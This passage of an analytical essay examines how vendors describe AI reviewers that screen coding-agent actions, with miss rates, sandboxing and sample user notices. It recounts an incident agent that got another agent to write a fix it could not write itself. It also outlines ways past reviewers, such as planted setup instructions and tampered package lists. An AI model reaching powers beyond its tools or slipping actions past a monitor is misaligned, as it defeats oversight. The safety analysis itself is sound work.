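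Even between businesses, a vendor cannot be certain that its terms will hold. Anthropic warned investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do. The caps also do not bind outsiders, such as a company whose systems someone else's agent has damaged. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents.

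## Boundary or aid: how developers should describe these features

Developers of automatic reviewers agree that a reviewer stops many dangerous actions and that nobody can guarantee it will stop a particular one, but they disagree about what to tell users. Some call the reviewer an aid or a convenience, and others call it a safety feature. Another option is to avoid a single label and publish what the reviewer checks and how often it fails. A vendor can also limit what the agent can reach, so that safety depends less on the wording. Companies often combine these approaches. Much of the disagreement is about what users do after they read a description, which few researchers have studied in coding agents.

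### An aid or a convenience

The case for a modest description is that vendors should not promise what their products cannot deliver, and no vendor can promise that a model will judge every action correctly. A stronger description may also lead people to rely on the reviewer too much. Cursor reasoned along these lines when it called Auto-review a "best-effort convenience", and Crosley defended Anthropic's similar reply to Rehberger as honest.

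The vendors' own miss rates support the claim that reviewers make mistakes. The evidence for overreliance is weaker and comes mainly from experiments with cars, in which a more ambitious name and training led drivers to expect more of the same system.

Even if both claims are true, they justify only refusing to guarantee anything, not using the word "convenience", which describes what a feature is for. A smoke alarm doesn't guarantee safety either, but its maker would not call it a convenience. A user who takes the word literally will understand that the reviewer saves clicks, but may not realise that it also checks for danger.

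The word can also steer cautious people towards a worse option. Cursor advised users who wanted strict control to keep an allowlist and approve other calls themselves. This suits someone who reads commands well. But in Anthropic's August test, a person would have had to refuse more than 89% of the dangerous commands to beat the reviewer, and the average tester refused 13.6%. Cursor has not published its reviewer's miss rate, so its users cannot work out how careful they would need to be to do better.

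Supporters of modest wording can answer by dropping "convenience" and keeping "aid", a word that does not deny that the feature prevents harm. They can also point cautious users to a sandbox instead of manual approval.

Modest wording does little if the interface steers users toward the feature anyway. In *Run mode not respected*, a forum thread about a June 2026 version of Cursor, Paul_Boudreaux complained that an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox had changed the run mode globally without consent. A reply called the checkbox "an intentional nudge" to introduce the feature. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user asked why the setting kept returning to Auto-review. The reply explained that Cursor ticked the box in advance, and that clicking Run with it ticked made a lasting change to the mode. It added that run modes are only best-effort guardrails. A user who had read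 that disclaimer and chosen the allowlist could therefore be switched to Auto-review after approving a single command.

### A safety feature

People don't expect a safety feature to work every time, so a vendor can use the term without promising perfection. In tests, automated reviewers stop dangerous commands that tired or inattentive users approve. Users choose between modes partly by their descriptions, so some may stay in bypass mode if a vendor undersells its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accordingly call OpenAI's reviewer a safer default. Gomes and McPeak write that Cursor's classifier helps "improve safety" and that Auto-review is now the default for new users.

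Simon Willison, who prefers auto mode to constant approval prompts, accepts part of this argument. But he noted in August that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also worries more about attackers who plant instructions than about agents that accidentally delete the wrong files.

He described an attack he thought a reviewer might miss. A software package comes with instructions to download some model files with a small helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this. The command looks like ordinary setup, and the harm is in code that the agent has not yet downloaded.

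Anthropic's current rules generally block downloading and running code, so the reviewer might stop the helper. But they allow an agent to install packages that the project already lists, so an attacker who got the helper onto that list would have a better chance of getting it past the reviewer. Willison raised a related problem when auto mode launched in March. The default rules let an agent install from a project's requirements file, which could bring in a package version that an attacker had tampered with.

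The main objection to the term "safety feature" is that users may take it as a guarantee. It also doesn't indicate how much protection the feature gives compared with what the user did before.

A vendor can state which alternative a mode is safer than. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that "Automatically approve" has a layer of protection that "Skip all approvals" lacks, and adds that "no defense is perfect and no mode replaces your judgment." This helps someone choosing between those two modes, but is less useful to someone who starts in "Automatically approve" because it is the default in the newer side panel, and who might otherwise have approved each action by hand.

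Stating the comparison also leaves unclear which actions the reviewer covers. In the same guide, Anthropic writes that "every action still gets reviewed before it happens". But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that if a user has set a connected service's tool to "Always allow", it runs without screening unless the service marks it as destructive. The newer side panel runs as a Cowork session, so a user who read only the Chrome guide could overestimate the protection.

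### What the reviewer checks and misses

Users deciding how far to rely on a reviewer need to know which actions it checks, how often it misjudges them and what the vendor will do when it fails. A one-word label can't convey all of this, and users can't learn the miss rate from experience. Specific descriptions of failures also look more promising than general warnings. These are the main reasons for developers to publish a short statement of how much protection they have measured, instead of choosing a label.

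Anthropic came close to this in its March account, where it called the 17% miss rate "the honest number", gave the size of the test and described the most common kind of mistake.

Microsoft takes a similar approach in its Visual Studio Code security guide, but without error rates. A table lists an "important limit" for each control. The sandbox, for example, covers supported processes but not every tool. Microsoft also notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, gives a command that shows which restrictions are in force, and warns against "treating fewer prompts as evidence that actions are safe".

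Users need this kind of detail for enforced limits too. Willison has complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, and that without it "it's hard to know how much I can trust them". He praised Anthropic's May account of how it contains Claude for providing that detail.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure what agents decided and what data the agents used behind the scenes, which suggests more detail would help there. The researchers recommend showing more clearly whether an action can be undone, and separating what an agent has permission to do from what the user intended.

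But few people read such statements, and it is hard to choose which number to include. Anthropic has published miss rates from 5.7% to 17% for different tests, and a vendor could pick the lowest. The rates also go out of date. In March, Anthropic's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November the default model was Sonnet 5 and many of the rules had changed, so a published rate needs a date and a version.

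Targeted attacks are a harder problem because developers can infer little about them from a rate measured on a fixed test. In Crosley's analysis of Rehberger's attack, every step looked reasonable on its own and the harm came from the combination. A miss rate that counts individual actions doesn't measure harm caused by a combination of steps.

A statement of what the reviewer misses can help even if few people read it, because some readers set restrictions for others. At Garner Health, administrators made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through central settings. If one employee in twenty read the statement, about 28 people would know what the reviewer misses, but a single administrator who read it and required a sandbox could protect all 550.

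A vendor can report results for accidents and targeted attacks separately, and warn that a determined attacker may do much better than the test attacks did. That would be accurate, but it would not give users a probability they could use for planning. For attacks, the most useful part of the vendor's statement may be the advice on when to use isolation.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety, directs designers to start by removing a hazard if they can. They should then add guards against what remains, which protect even people who never read the manual, and only then inform users about the risk that is left.

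The standard covers machines, so it applies to agents only by analogy. A vendor might remove one hazard by leaving out a tool that can delete databases, contain others with a sandbox, and warn users about whatever the sandbox still allows. An automatic reviewer works without the user's attention, as a machine guard does, but it has to recognise each danger, so it is more like a safety sensor that sometimes fails to detect a hand.

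In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, applies much the same order to company agents. He says security teams should make the risk from agents "legible and bounded". If an administrator's worst fear is that an agent will delete the production database, Clinton recommends removing the delete action from the agent's tools. He also warns that an agent with a browser or a command line might reach the database another way.

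Anthropic made the most detailed argument for this approach when it explained the design of Claude Cowork. It reasoned that the average Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands and can therefore judge an approval prompt. Cowork is for general office work, and its average user is much less likely to be able to read them. Anthropic's example was `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. A user who can't read this command can't meaningfully approve it, however carefully they look.

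Anthropic concluded that when approval requires expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a limit that is "absolute and always-on". The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a virtual machine that could access only the user's chosen folder and a folder of Claude's settings, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Claude could still damage files in the chosen folder, but it could reach nothing else on the computer until the user connected other services.

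The same reasoning counts against relying on a warning, since a person who can't judge a shell command probably can't judge what "not a security boundary" means for their files.

Isolation has drawbacks, however, and people respond by weakening it. Frustrated Codex users, for example, switched to Full Access. In March, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuration and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Clinton warns that if a company bans agents, employees will use them without monitoring.

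Anthropic relaxed the original design because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. It moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands run in the virtual machine, but Claude's web requests and its changes to connected folders happen on the user's device, where the application's permission rules control them. Anthropic said the change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricted the code the agent ran.

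Cowork tasks now run in isolated environments on Anthropic's servers, and an automatic reviewer screens many actions. Anthropic acknowledges that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does" through connected email, folders and websites. When Claude operates applications on the user's screen, there is no sandbox. Anthropic tells users not to expect to check every command, but to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. Office workers can judge such patterns more easily than a shell command. For actions outside the isolated environment, less technical users again depend on the reviewer and their own attention.

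How much a sandbox protects people therefore depends on how many keep it on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox stops 95% of some kind of harm but 40% of users turn it off. Across all users, it then stops 57%. A reviewer that stops 83%, as Anthropic's did with real oversteps in March, would stop more if everyone kept it on. The sandbox would do better than the reviewer only if more than 87% of users kept the sandbox on. If every user had the reviewer and 60% also kept the sandbox, the two together would stop about 93%, assuming their failures were independent. This supports Anthropic's description of auto mode in May as "one layer of defense-in-depth inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one".

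Narrower limits can make people less likely to turn isolation off. Cowork has offered a folder connection that lets Claude change files but not delete them. Clinton suggests that an agent that uses web search results while handling email should be able to write drafts but not send them. Each limit removes one dangerous action and leaves most of the agent's usefulness.

Clinton also describes a case where such limits held when an agent behaved unexpectedly. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack (a workplace messaging service) and create documents, but it could not change code. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, before the person on call had arrived, the agent worked out the cause and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed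 the fix before it went into production.

Clinton takes this as evidence that limits work even when a model is unpredictable. But the limits had a gap, because a permitted messaging channel gave the agent indirect access to a power its own tools lacked. The human review at the end mattered because limiting the agent's tools had not ruled out what happened. Developers therefore need to describe what an agent's limits still allow, even when the agent is well contained.

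### Four notices for one reviewer

The four notices below are written for an imaginary coding agent. Its reviewer checks shell commands and web requests but not edits inside the project folder. The test figures are the ones Anthropic reported for its own reviewer in March and August.

Describing the reviewer as an aid:

> Automatic review is on. A second AI model now answers most approval requests, so the agent will interrupt you less often. The second model can make mistakes, so its review is an aid, not a security boundary.

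Describing it as a safety feature:

> Safety review is on. A second AI model checks commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In our tests, it stopped over six times as many dangerous commands as people did.

Stating the measured protection:

> A second AI model now reviews shell commands and web requests, but not edits inside your project. In a March 2026 test, it missed 9 of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A deliberate attack may succeed more often. We recommend turning on the sandbox with the button below before you work with passwords, customer data or live systems.

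Letting the design carry the burden:

> The agent can change files only in the folder "shop-website" and can connect only to the three sites listed below. It cannot see your saved passwords. A second AI model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The agent can still damage files in this folder, so we save a copy every hour.

The last notice requires a different product, because the vendor has to turn on the sandbox and make the copies before the notice is true. The table gives a plausible response to each notice.

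| Notice | Novice | Expert | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Leaves the reviewer on without understanding the caution, or goes back to approving actions by hand | Adds a sandbox or deny rules for risky work | Requires isolation, or turns the reviewer off |
| Safety feature | Leaves it on and checks less | Looks for the test behind the claim | Makes it the default, perhaps without a sandbox |
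| Measured protection | Skips the text, or presses the button | Turns on the sandbox for sensitive work | Compares products and sets a policy |
| Design | Works within the limits without having to decide anything | Widens the limits when they block a task | Chooses the folders and sites, and handles exceptions |

Nobody has tested these notices, and some of the predictions have better support than others. The best evidence is about novices who go back to manual approval. In Yan's experiment, non-programmers who approved each action by hand let through 40% of the overreaching ones, so a notice that scares such users away from a reviewer could leave them less safe.

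The prediction that novices will check less after reading about a "safety feature" is based only on an analogy with the car experiments. In the private-browsing experiment, even the best explanation barely beat a vague one, which is a reason to expect little from the measured statement. A button may help more than the sentences above it, because the reader can act without working out how, but that is a guess.

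Experts widen limits that get in their way, as some OpenAI staff did with their Python rules, but it is less certain that a warning would make them add protection. Willison wants a sandbox by default, but Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of incidents or concerning practices were less careful about approvals.

The predictions about administrators have the least support. Clinton says Anthropic usually enables an agent for a small group, watches the records and then expands access, while Garner Health made auto mode the default for everyone. In Claude Code, an administrator who distrusts the vendor's description can at least use a central setting to remove auto mode for the whole organisation, even from sessions already running in it.

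A vendor could test these notices by showing each one to a random group of new users. With about 680 people per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sandbox use from 10% to 15%. It should measure sandbox use again a month later, because some people would turn the sandbox off once it blocked something they needed. It should also ask users which actions the reviewer would stop, since a notice could increase sandbox use even if users misunderstand what the reviewer does.

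### Whether to fix failures

A vendor that calls its reviewer an aid still has to decide separately what to do when someone reports a way around it, because a feature without a guarantee can still have a defect. Anthropic's reply to Rehberger, as he reported it, explains why the company had not promised to stop his attack, but not why it would not treat the attack as something to fix.

A vendor can say that a control is not guaranteed to work and still act when it fails. OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic have all worked to address bypasses of controls they did not guarantee.

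Microsoft's Windows policy does connect the two decisions. This works reasonably well for ordinary code, where a patch can permanently fix a particular flaw. A model's mistakes are harder to remove one at a time. Anthropic wrote in March that it had tried rewording the instructions to stop its reviewer from misreading users' consent, but had found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A vendor therefore can't reasonably promise to fix every misjudgement, but it can make different commitments for different reports.

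| What someone reports | What the vendor can commit to |
|---|---|
| A bug lets a command run without the review it should have had | Fixing it like any other software defect |
| A repeatable method gets harmful commands past the reviewer | Reproducing it, adding it to the test set and publishing what changed |
| The reviewer misjudged one command once | Counting it towards the miss rate |

A vendor can accept a report without paying a reward or setting a deadline, and can group similar attacks together. This addresses the possible objections that accepting every report would bring too many, since a model can be fooled in endless ways, and that accepting one would seem to admit the feature was a boundary after all. If vendors close reports, researchers may stop sending them, as the Project Zero researcher's silence about User Account Control showed.

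Under these commitments, Rehberger's attack would count as a repeatable method. Anthropic could have accepted the report, tested the attack against its 1 September release and published the result. Auto mode would have remained an aid, but users would have known whether the attack still worked.
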